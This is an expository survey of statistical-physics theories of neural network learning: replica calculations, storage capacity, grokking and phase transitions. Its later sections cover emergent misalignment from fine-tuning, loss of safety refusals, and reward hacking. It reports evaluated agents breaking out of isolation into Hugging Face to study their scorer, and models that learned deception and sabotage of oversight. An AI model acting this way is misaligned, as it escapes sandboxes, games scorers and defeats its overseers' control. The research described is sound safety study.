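$$\mathbb E\log Z = \lim_{s\to0}\frac1s\log\mathbb E[Z^s].$$

The right-hand side is easier to compute when $s$ is a whole number. $Z^s$ is then the partition function of $s$ copies of the system, called replicas, which all have the same couplings. If the couplings are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins, averaging over them gives, apart from a negligible factor,

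$$\mathbb E[Z^s] \approx \sum_{w^1,\dots,w^s}\exp\Big(\frac{N\beta^2}{4}\sum_{a,b}q_{ab}^2\Big),\qquad q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i w_i^aw_i^b.$$

The couplings have disappeared, but the replicas now interact through their overlaps $q_{ab}$. The overlap is 1 when two replicas are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For large $N$, one set of overlaps dominates the sum, so a problem with $N$ spins reduces to finding an $s\times s$ table of numbers. The simplest guess, called replica symmetry, is that all pairs of different replicas have the same overlap $q$. This gives a formula in $s$, and the theorist finally sets $s$ to zero.

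That last step is not rigorous, because values at whole numbers do not determine the values in between. For example, if $g=\log Z$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 10, then $\mathbb E[Z^s]=e^{5s^2}$, and the trick correctly gives 0 for the average of $\log Z$. Multiplying the probability density of $g$ by $1+\sin(\pi g/10)$ leaves every whole-number moment $\mathbb E[Z^s]$ unchanged but raises the average of $\log Z$ to 1.9. The usual calculation also lets $N$ go to infinity before $s$ goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

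Replica symmetry can also fail. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick assumed it when they solved this model in 1975, and obtained a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements. A few years later Giorgio Parisi found a solution in which the overlaps take a range of values. This changed the calculated lowest energy per spin from −0.798 to −0.763. Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that Parisi's formula is a bound on the true free energy, and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that it is exact.

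Mathematicians have since confirmed many replica results for learning too. The simplest cases are those where the student uses the correct distributions for the teacher's weights and label noise. The teacher is then statistically indistinguishable from a random draw from the student's posterior, which justifies replica symmetry.

### How much a network can store

In 1982, John Hopfield proposed a network that stores patterns as low-energy states of a spin system. To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$ of $N$ random signs, it uses the couplings $J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu$. If the network starts from a damaged pattern and each neuron takes the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, the network should repair the damage. Each neuron receives a signal of size 1 from the correct pattern and noise with variance about $P/N$ from the others.

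Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used replicas in 1985 to calculate how many patterns the network can hold. With $\alpha=P/N$ and no thermal noise, the overlap $m$ between the network's state and the stored pattern is $m=\mathrm{erf}(y)$, where erf is the error function and $y$ solves

$$\frac{\mathrm{erf}(y)}{y}-\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}e^{-y^2}=\sqrt{2\alpha}.$$

The left-hand side never exceeds 0.525, so the equation has a solution only up to $\alpha\approx0.138$. At that limit $m$ is 0.967, so fewer than 2% of the neurons are wrong. No state resembling the pattern remains above that limit. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore recall about 138 patterns almost perfectly, but if it stores many more, it can no longer recall any of them.

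Elizabeth Gardner asked in 1988 how much a network could store with the *best* weights instead of Hopfield's. She considered the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs the sign of $w\cdot x$, and gave it random inputs with random labels. She used replicas to average the logarithm of the volume of weights that classify every pattern correctly. If each pattern also has to clear the boundary by a margin $\kappa$, with weights of mean square 1 and $w\cdot x$ divided by $\sqrt N$, the volume vanishes when the number of patterns per weight reaches

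$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt\right]^{-1}.$$

With no margin the integral is $\tfrac12$, so the capacity is two patterns per weight. A margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the formula in 2003.

For $\kappa=0$ we can check the answer without replicas. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the chance that a perceptron with $N$ weights can fit $P$ random labels equals the chance of fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ fair coin tosses. The threshold becomes sharper as the perceptron grows:

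| Weights | 1.8 patterns per weight | 2 patterns per weight | 2.2 patterns per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | under 0.01% |

These results affect how to interpret the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, whose small Inception network had to fit only about 0.03 labels per parameter. Gardner's formula does not cover deep networks, but a perceptron could easily fit random labels at this ratio.

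### A sudden jump to perfect generalisation

Fitting random labels is pure memorisation. To study generalisation, we can use labels supplied by a teacher perceptron. The teacher has $N$ weights, each 1 or −1, and the student has weights of the same kind.

Counting the students that fit the data shows why learning can be sudden. If a student's weights have overlap $R$ with the teacher's, the two disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon=\arccos(R)/\pi$ of random inputs. There are about $e^{Nh(R)}$ such students, where $h(R)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ and $p=(1+R)/2$. Each fits $\alpha N$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$, so the average number that fit them all is about

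$$\exp\Big(N\big[h(R)+\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon)\big]\Big).$$

When $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.45, the exponent is negative for every $R$ below 1, so only the teacher's weights remain. The last wrong students to disappear have an overlap near 0.7 and an error of about 25%. Students that are almost right disappear much earlier, because even one wrong weight causes about 80 mistakes with 10,000 weights and 12,500 examples. The error therefore drops from a large value straight to zero.

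This calculation averages the number of students rather than its logarithm, so unusual datasets inflate the result. Géza Györgyi used the replica method in 1990 to find the jump for typical data, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves that it occurs at $\alpha\approx1.249$. No method can succeed below $\alpha=1$, because each label supplies at most one bit and the teacher contains $N$ bits. When the weights follow a continuous distribution mixed with zeros, the best possible error falls smoothly rather than jumping.

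The teacher can be hard to find even with enough data. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* gives a separate threshold for approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm for such problems. Between the two thresholds, the examples determine the teacher, but the algorithm cannot find it.

### Multi-layer networks near interpolation

For decades, replica calculations covered mainly single neurons and networks with a few hidden neurons. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extended the method to networks with several hidden layers, whose widths grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$. The number of examples is $\alpha d^2$, so it grows in proportion to the number of weights. With 200 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and $\alpha=3$, there are 20,000 hidden weights and 120,000 examples.

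The theory makes strict assumptions: the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the labels come from a random teacher with the same architecture as the student. The student is given the distributions of the teacher's weights and of the noise, and predicts by averaging over its posterior. The theory covers most activation functions with one hidden layer, but excludes the standard ones with three or more hidden layers.

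The calculation also assumes that, for a new random input, the outputs of several networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues could not prove this, but they tested one consequence of it numerically and found an average discrepancy of 1.5%. They believe their formulas are exact in some cases and are unsure about others. For one quadratic network, their equations sometimes predict a transition that a rigorous result rules out, although the free energy from their equations never differs from the rigorous one by more than about 1%.

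The theory predicts that learning happens in two phases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, while its weights remain unrelated to the teacher's. Above a critical $\alpha$, individual student neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. The student first learns the teacher neurons with the largest output weights. Output weights of two different sizes produce two transitions, and continuously varying output weights produce an endless sequence of them. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second.

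The sizes of these changes are as relevant to safety as their timing. In one simulation with two sizes of output weight, the second transition, at $\alpha\approx5$, clearly changed the hidden weights but hardly affected the test error. Test error can therefore be a poor indicator of a change inside a network when the neurons involved have little influence on the average output.

### Stuck before the transition

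The predictions agreed closely with simulations of networks with up to a few hundred inputs. Most of these simulations started at or near the teacher's weights, which tests whether the specialised solution exists and has the predicted error but does not show that training can find it.

Barbier and colleagues therefore also started from random weights. When the output weights were all equal or took a few fixed values, both a posterior sampler and Adam quickly reached a plateau and stayed there for a long time. The theory predicts the plateau's height. The plateau corresponds to a metastable state, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. The time to escape it grew exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. For output weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the tests were inconclusive about whether the specialised solution is hard to find.

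With ReLU neurons, Adam plateaued at twice the error of the unspecialised solution, because it produces a single network rather than an average over the posterior. A student with five times as many neurons as the teacher came close to the error predicted for an average of five posterior samples, which is 1.2 times that of the unspecialised solution. So the extra neurons reduced the error but did not help the student specialise.

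The theory also held up when the inputs were shrunken images of handwritten digits, except when data were scarce. However, the labels still came from a random teacher network, so this tested realistic inputs but not a realistic task. Barbier and colleagues point out that language models also have comparable numbers of parameters and training tokens, and hope that some of their insights carry over. But human-written text has no teacher network whose neurons a student could match, so it is unclear what would specialise.

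### Grokking as a phase transition

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training examples, is the best-known abrupt change during training. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic, including addition modulo a prime $P$, which is like adding hours on a $P$-hour clock.

Researchers have worked out how small networks solve this task after grokking. A neuron represents the numbers $n$ and $m$ by waves, $\cos(2\pi kn/P)$ and $\cos(2\pi km/P)$. Squaring the sum of the waves produces their product, which contains $\cos(2\pi k(n+m)/P)$, a term that depends only on $n+m$ modulo $P$. Neurons with suitably shifted waves cancel the unwanted terms.

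Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated when such neurons should appear in a network with one hidden layer. They described each neuron by an order parameter $\Phi$, the strength of one wave in its weights. The probability of a given value is proportional to $e^{-P\,S(\Phi)}$. With simplified coefficients, their $S$ has the form

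$$S(\Phi)=\Phi-g\,\Phi^2+\Phi^3,\qquad \Phi\ge0,$$

where $g$ rises as the training noise falls, and falls as the network's remaining error shrinks. The cubic term comes from an extra penalty on large weights, which they chose to simplify the calculation.

$S$ always has a minimum at $\Phi=0$, where the neuron has not learned the wave. When $g$ is large enough, it has a second minimum near $\Phi=1$. At $g=1.9$ the second minimum is 0.09 higher than the first, so a neuron is less likely to be there by a factor of about $e^{0.09P}$, which is 2.5 for $P=10$ and 8,000 for $P=100$. At $g=2$ the two minima are equally deep, and above that the second is deeper. In the limit of large $P$, the most probable value of $\Phi$ therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $g=2$. This is a first-order transition, in which one minimum replaces another, separate minimum as the deepest.

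The network as a whole changes gradually, because once some neurons learn the wave, the remaining error shrinks, which lowers $g$ and stops more neurons from switching. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour under compression, where droplets form gradually because each one relieves the pressure. In their example with $P=401$, the mixture of learned and unlearned neurons begins when the noise falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the network's remaining error falls by about 30% in between. Although each neuron changes discontinuously, the error only bends sharply, which is much milder than the leap from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy in a typical grokking plot.

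### What the tests show

These figures for modular addition come from solving the theory's equations, so they do not test the theory. However, the waves it predicts match the form of the weights that Andrey Gromov found earlier.

Rubin and colleagues tested a different case by training networks. A teacher's output was a linear function of its input plus a smaller cubic term in the same direction, and the student had to learn both. The transition depends on a single combination of quantities,

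$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the input dimension, $N$ the width, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the scale of the output weights. The calculation puts the critical value at $u\approx30.2$. For their smallest networks, with 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, this corresponds to $\sigma^2=0.18$.

They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, scaling the other quantities to keep $u$ unchanged. The point at which the networks began to learn the cubic term was close to 0.18 and became sharper as the networks grew. Past that point, the distribution of the neurons' overlap with the teacher acquired extra peaks near 1 and −1, as predicted. This is good evidence that neurons in these networks undergo a first-order transition.

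The theory is weaker evidence about grokking. It describes how networks trained to equilibrium change as the noise or the amount of data varies, so it does not predict how many training steps pass before a network generalises. Its main approximation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, which is what makes grokking surprising. They report that the same changes in features occur with finite datasets, where there is a gap.

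Another explanation, from work that *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) builds on, concerns the delay itself. It holds that a network first fits its training examples in the lazy regime and generalises only later, when its features change. For the delay to occur, the training set must be large enough to allow generalisation but not so large that generalisation is easy from the start. Experiments that rescaled the network's output, as Chizat and colleagues had done to make training lazy, supported this explanation. *Why Do You Grok?* calls it the most promising theory and analyses why modular addition is hard in the lazy regime.

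The two explanations are compatible, since the lazy regime could explain the delay and the transition could explain the kind of features that eventually appear. But a delay between two stages of training can occur without a phase transition, and a plot of accuracy over time does not show whether there was one.

Vaintrob cites a physics calculation against singular learning theory that also uses modular addition as its task. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* states that the leading coefficient of the free energy in this calculation is a numerical integral over the distribution of the neurons' weights, whereas a learning coefficient must be a rational number. If the calculation is right, no singularity could supply the leading term at realistic amounts of data.

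### Telling a transition from a steep curve

Strictly, a phase transition occurs only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite network, average quantities at equilibrium normally change smoothly with the noise, even if quickly, so one steep curve cannot establish a transition. The experiment has to be repeated at several sizes, with ratios such as examples per weight held fixed, to see whether the curve keeps getting steeper around the same point. Rubin and colleagues' cubic experiment and the table for the perceptron both pass this test.

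A first-order transition should also leave other signs. Near the critical point, neurons or whole networks should fall into two groups, with few in between. The outcome should also depend on the starting weights. Barbier and colleagues found this in their networks, which reached different errors when training started from the teacher's weights than when it started from random ones.

Steep learning curves can also have more ordinary causes than phase transitions. The two-weight network in the opening section sat on a plateau and then improved quickly because it started near a saddle point. The way we score a model can also produce a steep curve. If an answer needs 20 correct tokens and each is right independently with probability 0.9, the whole answer is right 12% of the time. Raising the probability per token to 0.99 raises this to 82%. A graph of correct answers would show a sudden new ability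 even if accuracy per token had improved gradually, so it helps to also plot a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

Huang and Deng are similarly careful about the change from lazy training to feature learning. They describe it as a crossover that resembles symmetry breaking, and say that whether it is ever sharp depends on the model.

### Could theory warn of a change in a large model?

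None of these results gives such a warning for a deployed language model. A theorist needs a distribution for the data and an order parameter for the change to calculate a critical point. The perceptron and multi-layer results use the overlap with a known teacher, and the modular-addition result uses the strength of a known wave. Nobody has a comparable quantity for deception. Developers also cannot train hundreds of frontier models at matched sizes to see whether a curve sharpens.

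Even with the right order parameter, a first-order transition can happen with little warning. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outliers, the few neurons that have already learned the new feature, as a sign that grokking is near. In the simplified model, this works worse as the system grows. With $P=1{,}000$ and $g=1.9$, which is 5% below the critical value, the chance that a neuron is near the second minimum is about $10^{-39}$, so no real network would contain one. At $g=1.99$ the chance is about 1 in 20,000, so outliers appear only when the transition is already very close. Continuous transitions are easier to anticipate because fluctuations grow steadily as the system approaches the critical point.

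Metastability is a further problem because a network with enough data to specialise can stay on its plateau for a long time and then change without any change in the data. Knowing the critical amount of data would not let a developer predict when this will happen. An evaluation run during the plateau could miss a solution that the network would reach with further training.

The best example of a warning comes from studying a mechanism, not from the replica method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-workers worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition and measured the parts of the mechanism throughout training. These measures improved steadily while test accuracy was still poor, so someone watching them could have seen the change coming. But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed a network that had finished grokking. For a dangerous behaviour that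 no model has yet shown, they would have no finished mechanism to analyse. Fine-tuning is a more practical place to look for abrupt changes, since researchers can repeat it many times on the same model.

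## Emergent misalignment and agent misconduct as tests of the theories

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that contained a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. An answer counted as misaligned only if a second model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

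The flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and co-workers trained another copy of the model on nearly identical code, but the users in the examples asked for the flaws for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Nobody seems to have predicted any of this from theory. Before publishing, Betley and co-workers asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

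### Personas and shared directions

The most influential explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining text how different kinds of people write, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes it write like a bad person. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of such people inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a learned set, here of 2.1 million. They then tested the 1,000 directions whose activity had grown most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding one of these, which they call the toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

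The same OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer but no bad text to copy. A single score carries little information, so the model probably already had a representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual directions produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The pretraining documents that the paper linked to these directions often contained stories about villains and domination.

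Nadaf's test is more demanding because the directions came from a model that had not yet been misaligned. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in internal activity gave a set of directions for each of four unrelated topics, and these sets largely overlapped. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model's activity raised the rate as high as 45.4%.

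But the model without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf can't tell whether the directions carry misalignment in particular or the ability to play any bad character.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether different kinds of bad advice also work through the same attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranked 368 heads in each by how strongly they pushed the activity in a misaligned direction, and replaced the output of the top five with the original model's output:

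| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001. But the models started from the same weights, and Haseeb and Tahir found all three misaligned directions using answers that the medical model had written. The rates also come from only nine questions.

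In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on answers in an openly evil character. This produced far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect. The result is weaker support for the character explanation than it seems, because the evil answers already display the malice that the judge looks for. The incorrect advice came from the OpenAI team, who had used it to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so its effect depends heavily on the model.

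Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on every combination of three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and found that misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. If fine-tuning simply switched the whole model to a worse character, misalignment should spread fairly evenly. The uneven spread may simply reflect that a summary leaves less room for harmful content than advice does, but the pattern also appeared in an artificial language where every task had two equally coherent answers, one of which the researchers had arbitrarily labelled misaligned.

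None of this research uses a theorem from algebraic geometry, kernel theory or statistical physics. It relies on interventions and ordinary linear algebra.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour, so we still need to know why training produces the broad change instead. Anna Soligo and co-workers compared the narrow and broad solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the training loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps its loss low under small random changes.

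The linear approximation behind kernel theory can explain why efficiency would matter. If fine-tuning is nearly linear, gradient descent on squared error finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the new data. Suppose the badness of a model's answers on topic $j$ is $sc+t_j$, where the weight $c$ affects every topic, $t_j$ affects only topic $j$, and $s$ is the strength of the shared part. All the weights start at zero, and we train the model until its badness on topic 1 is 1. The smallest change that achieves this is

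$$c=\frac{s}{1+s^2},\qquad t_1=\frac{1}{1+s^2},$$

so the badness on every *other* topic rises to $s^2/(1+s^2)$. This is 10% of the trained effect for $s=\tfrac13$, 50% for $s=1$ and 90% for $s=3$. Training on $k$ topics at once raises it to $ks^2/(1+ks^2)$. With $s=1$ and four topics, that is 80%.

Nadaf's experiments give this last prediction mixed support. When a fixed amount of bad data was split across four subjects, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% when it all came from one subject, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did, but it widened the log-probability gap between misaligned and aligned answers less.

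The calculation derives broad misalignment from stated assumptions, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the topics share a strong direction. Kernel theory does not give the value of $s$, so someone has to measure it in the pretrained model.

Nadaf made a closely related measurement, estimating to first order how one training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In this estimate, a step on insecure code raised the preference more than a step on the same code with the educational framing for 69% of the groups of questions. The estimate also predicted which questions would show the largest change in preference over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

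But the difference between the two framings was only about 7% of the effect they had in common. A step on harmless chat pointed more directly towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did (cosine 0.0233 against 0.0192). After full training, the judge did not find the models trained on insecure code more misaligned than those trained on educational code. The linear approximation therefore gives some information about how easily each answer changes, but it does not distinguish harmful from harmless data.

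Stability is closer to Watanabe's theory, because a solution that withstands disturbance has more low-loss volume around it. A natural test would be to compare the estimated local learning coefficients of a narrow and a broad solution with equal training loss. No one seems to have published this comparison. Soligo and co-workers' stability measure has a similar purpose but does not rely on Watanabe's theorem.

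Nadaf tested a related idea, that misalignment develops along a flat direction, where the weights can move with almost no increase in loss. In every direction tested, the loss rose as the square of the distance, with fitted exponents very close to 2. The loss also curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones, when it should have curved less if the idea were right.

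Nadaf describes the structure as a regular minimum, but the exponents cannot establish that it is regular. In the two-weight network $f=abx$, the point $(1,1)$ is singular, yet the loss rises as the square of the distance along every straight line through it except the one tangent to the curve $ab=1$. The experiment's borrowed measurement is still useful, because it shows that the tested directions are not flat.

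Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, looking for a narrower solution. No schedule produced much less misalignment at the same or a lower training loss. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but they point out that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum.

Gouki Minegishi and co-workers propose an explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must therefore overlap, so strengthening one feature also strengthens others that point in a similar direction. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and co-workers confirmed that the training data share a geometric space with a harmful direction. But chance overlap would have little effect, because two random directions in the 5,120 dimensions of Nadaf's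 model have a typical cosine of only 0.014. The directions for insecure code and harmful intent must be similar for some further reason. This explanation uses inner products but no borrowed theorem.

### Curvature and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. A simple geometric argument suggests that this should rarely happen. If refusal depends on 100 directions among a billion parameters, a random update has only about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

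Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that curvature steers training into the sensitive directions even when the first step avoids them. They measure damage as $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. If the fine-tuning loss has gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$ at the start, then after a short training time $t$

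$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

The first term does no harm if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, but $Hg$ may still point into them. The movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$ and the damage as $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-a-ab$, training starts from $a=b=0$, and safe behaviour requires $b=0$. The first step changes only $a$, but $b$ then grows at rate $a$. After training for a short time $t$, $b\approx t^2/2$, and the damage, measured as $b^2/2$, is about $t^4/8$.

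But the conditions that Springer and colleagues state do not guarantee this result. Their formula for damage leaves out higher-order terms, which can cancel the $t^4$ term. Suppose safe behaviour requires $b-a^2/2=0$ instead of $b=0$. The gradient, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix at the start are the same as before, so all the conditions still hold, but the damage is now about $t^8/128$. At $t=0.5$ it is about 250 times smaller than in the first version. Curvature can therefore steer training into unsafe directions, but the damage is not inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim.

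Their experiments also do not test the growth law. They calculated an overlap score by applying the damage formula to the actual change in the weights of two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but it failed on one dataset and showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. A developer can calculate the score only after fine-tuning the model, and so cannot use it to identify dangerous datasets before training. The proof relies mainly on a second-order Taylor expansion. The one imported theorem, the Davis–Kahan bound on how much eigenvectors rotate when a matrix changes, plays only a supporting role.

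Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured curvature before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples raised the share of dangerous requests that models answered from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Safety training had reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a control task of science questions. They conclude that the model still recognises dangerous requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. In support, giving the model a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the share of dangerous requests it answered, without changing the weights.

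The curvature is again something the mathematics measures but did not predict, and it may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues estimate the Fisher matrix from squared gradients of the refusals' log-probabilities, and these gradients shrink as a model becomes more confident in refusing. For a single choice between refusing and answering, the estimate is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. Raising $p$ from 50% to 95% lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, even if nothing else in the network changes. Part of the measured sharpening could therefore reflect only that the model became less confident in refusing, although that would not explain why the rise is confined to the last layers.

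### Does misalignment appear in a phase transition?

In 2025, Edward Turner and co-workers reported a phase transition during fine-tuning on bad advice. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, and saw its direction rotate over a short stretch of training, which corresponded to a change in the model's behaviour. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch then used a language model to score answers for properties such as alignment, and treated these scores as order parameters. They found that behaviour changed later than a peak in the size of the gradient suggested.

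These results establish a rapid change but not a strict phase transition, in which the change must become sharper around a critical value as the system grows. Turner and co-workers found the effect in models of several sizes, but that alone does not show that the change sharpens with model size.

A rotation can be quick without a critical value. Suppose an adapter learns two patterns whose strengths grow exponentially. The faster-growing pattern starts a thousand times weaker, but the ratio of its strength to the other's grows by a factor of $e$ per unit of time. The adapter's direction stays within 10° of the slower pattern for about 5.2 units, then turns from 10° to 80° in the next 3.5. The process is smooth and is the same at any network size. It would look similar to what the experiments found, but nobody has shown that it is what happened in them.

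Scoring can exaggerate the abruptness here too. The judge in Nadaf's experiments gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a small shift could move many answers across the threshold of 30 at once. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues plotted misalignment against training loss instead of time, and found that in most cases it rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. Springer and colleagues likewise describe apparently sudden safety failures as growing smoothly.

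*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) uses "phase transition" broadly, applying one framework to both changes in alignment and the chemistry that preceded life. It proposes two order parameters. One concerns how much corrupted data prevents a change from being detected, and the other how strongly a system's model of itself affects its behaviour. Neither measures misalignment, so the paper borrows vocabulary from physics but doesn't provide a critical value for fine-tuning.

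### Agents that break the rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

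Nobody seems to have published a derivation of such conduct, or of reward hacking by language-model agents more generally, using singular learning theory, kernel theory, mean-field theory, random matrix theory or the replica method. This does not show that a derivation is impossible.

The assumptions of these theories make them hard to apply to the incident. Watanabe's theorem and most of the other results assume independent examples from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect which examples it sees next, so the data change as the agent learns. The incident also took place during an evaluation, when a model's weights normally stay fixed. A theory of training could at most explain the tendencies the agents already had when the evaluation began.

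An elementary calculation does explain why reward hacking can take over during training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives a course of action $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This is a Gibbs distribution with $\beta$ as the temperature. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0.5, and the starting model uses the exploit once in 10,000 attempts. With $\beta=0.1$ the best policy uses it 1.5% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$ it does so 69% of the time.

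The formula needs the exploit, its reward and its starting probability as inputs. Developers who knew all three would usually fix the scorer. The formula also doesn't describe how the network represents the exploit, or predict whether learning to cheat on one task makes the model dishonest on others.

Experiments on that last point do not fit a simple persona account. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Askin and colleagues cite other research in which filtering out the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. Researchers therefore still have to test each model to find out whether cheating spreads, and to which behaviours.

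Applying mean-field theory to the many agents in the incident, with agents instead of neurons as the particles, would require new equations. The usual assumption of weak interactions would also be doubtful, because one agent's message can change what hundreds of others do.

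## When the mathematics became available and what it allowed people to define

The five borrowed tools were between about ten and more than fifty years old when theorists first applied them to neural networks. These dates can help us decide whether theorists had to wait for the right mathematics or whether it existed long before anyone had a use for it.

### Five tools and their dates

Some of the dates depend on what we count as the start. Nachman Aronszajn published a general theory of kernels in 1950, which makes that year a reasonable choice, although James Mercer had proved a central theorem in 1909. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson made the replica method a tool for spin glasses in 1975. Random matrix theory reached neural networks by 1991, when Yann Le Cun, Ido Kanter and Sara Solla used the eigenvalues of random covariance matrices to calculate how long a simple network takes to learn.

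| Tool | Mathematics ready | Applied to networks | Notion it made precise | Assumption that real networks break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of singularities | 1964 | About 1999 | Effective complexity | Data grow without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed |
| Kernel methods | 1950 | 1996 (random networks), 2018 (trained networks) | Lazy training | Features stay fixed |
| Mean-field limits | 1966 | 2018 | Feature learning in very wide networks | Width grows without limit while the data stay fixed |
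| Random matrix theory | 1967 | 1991 | Signal against noise in a spectrum | Matrix entries are independent |
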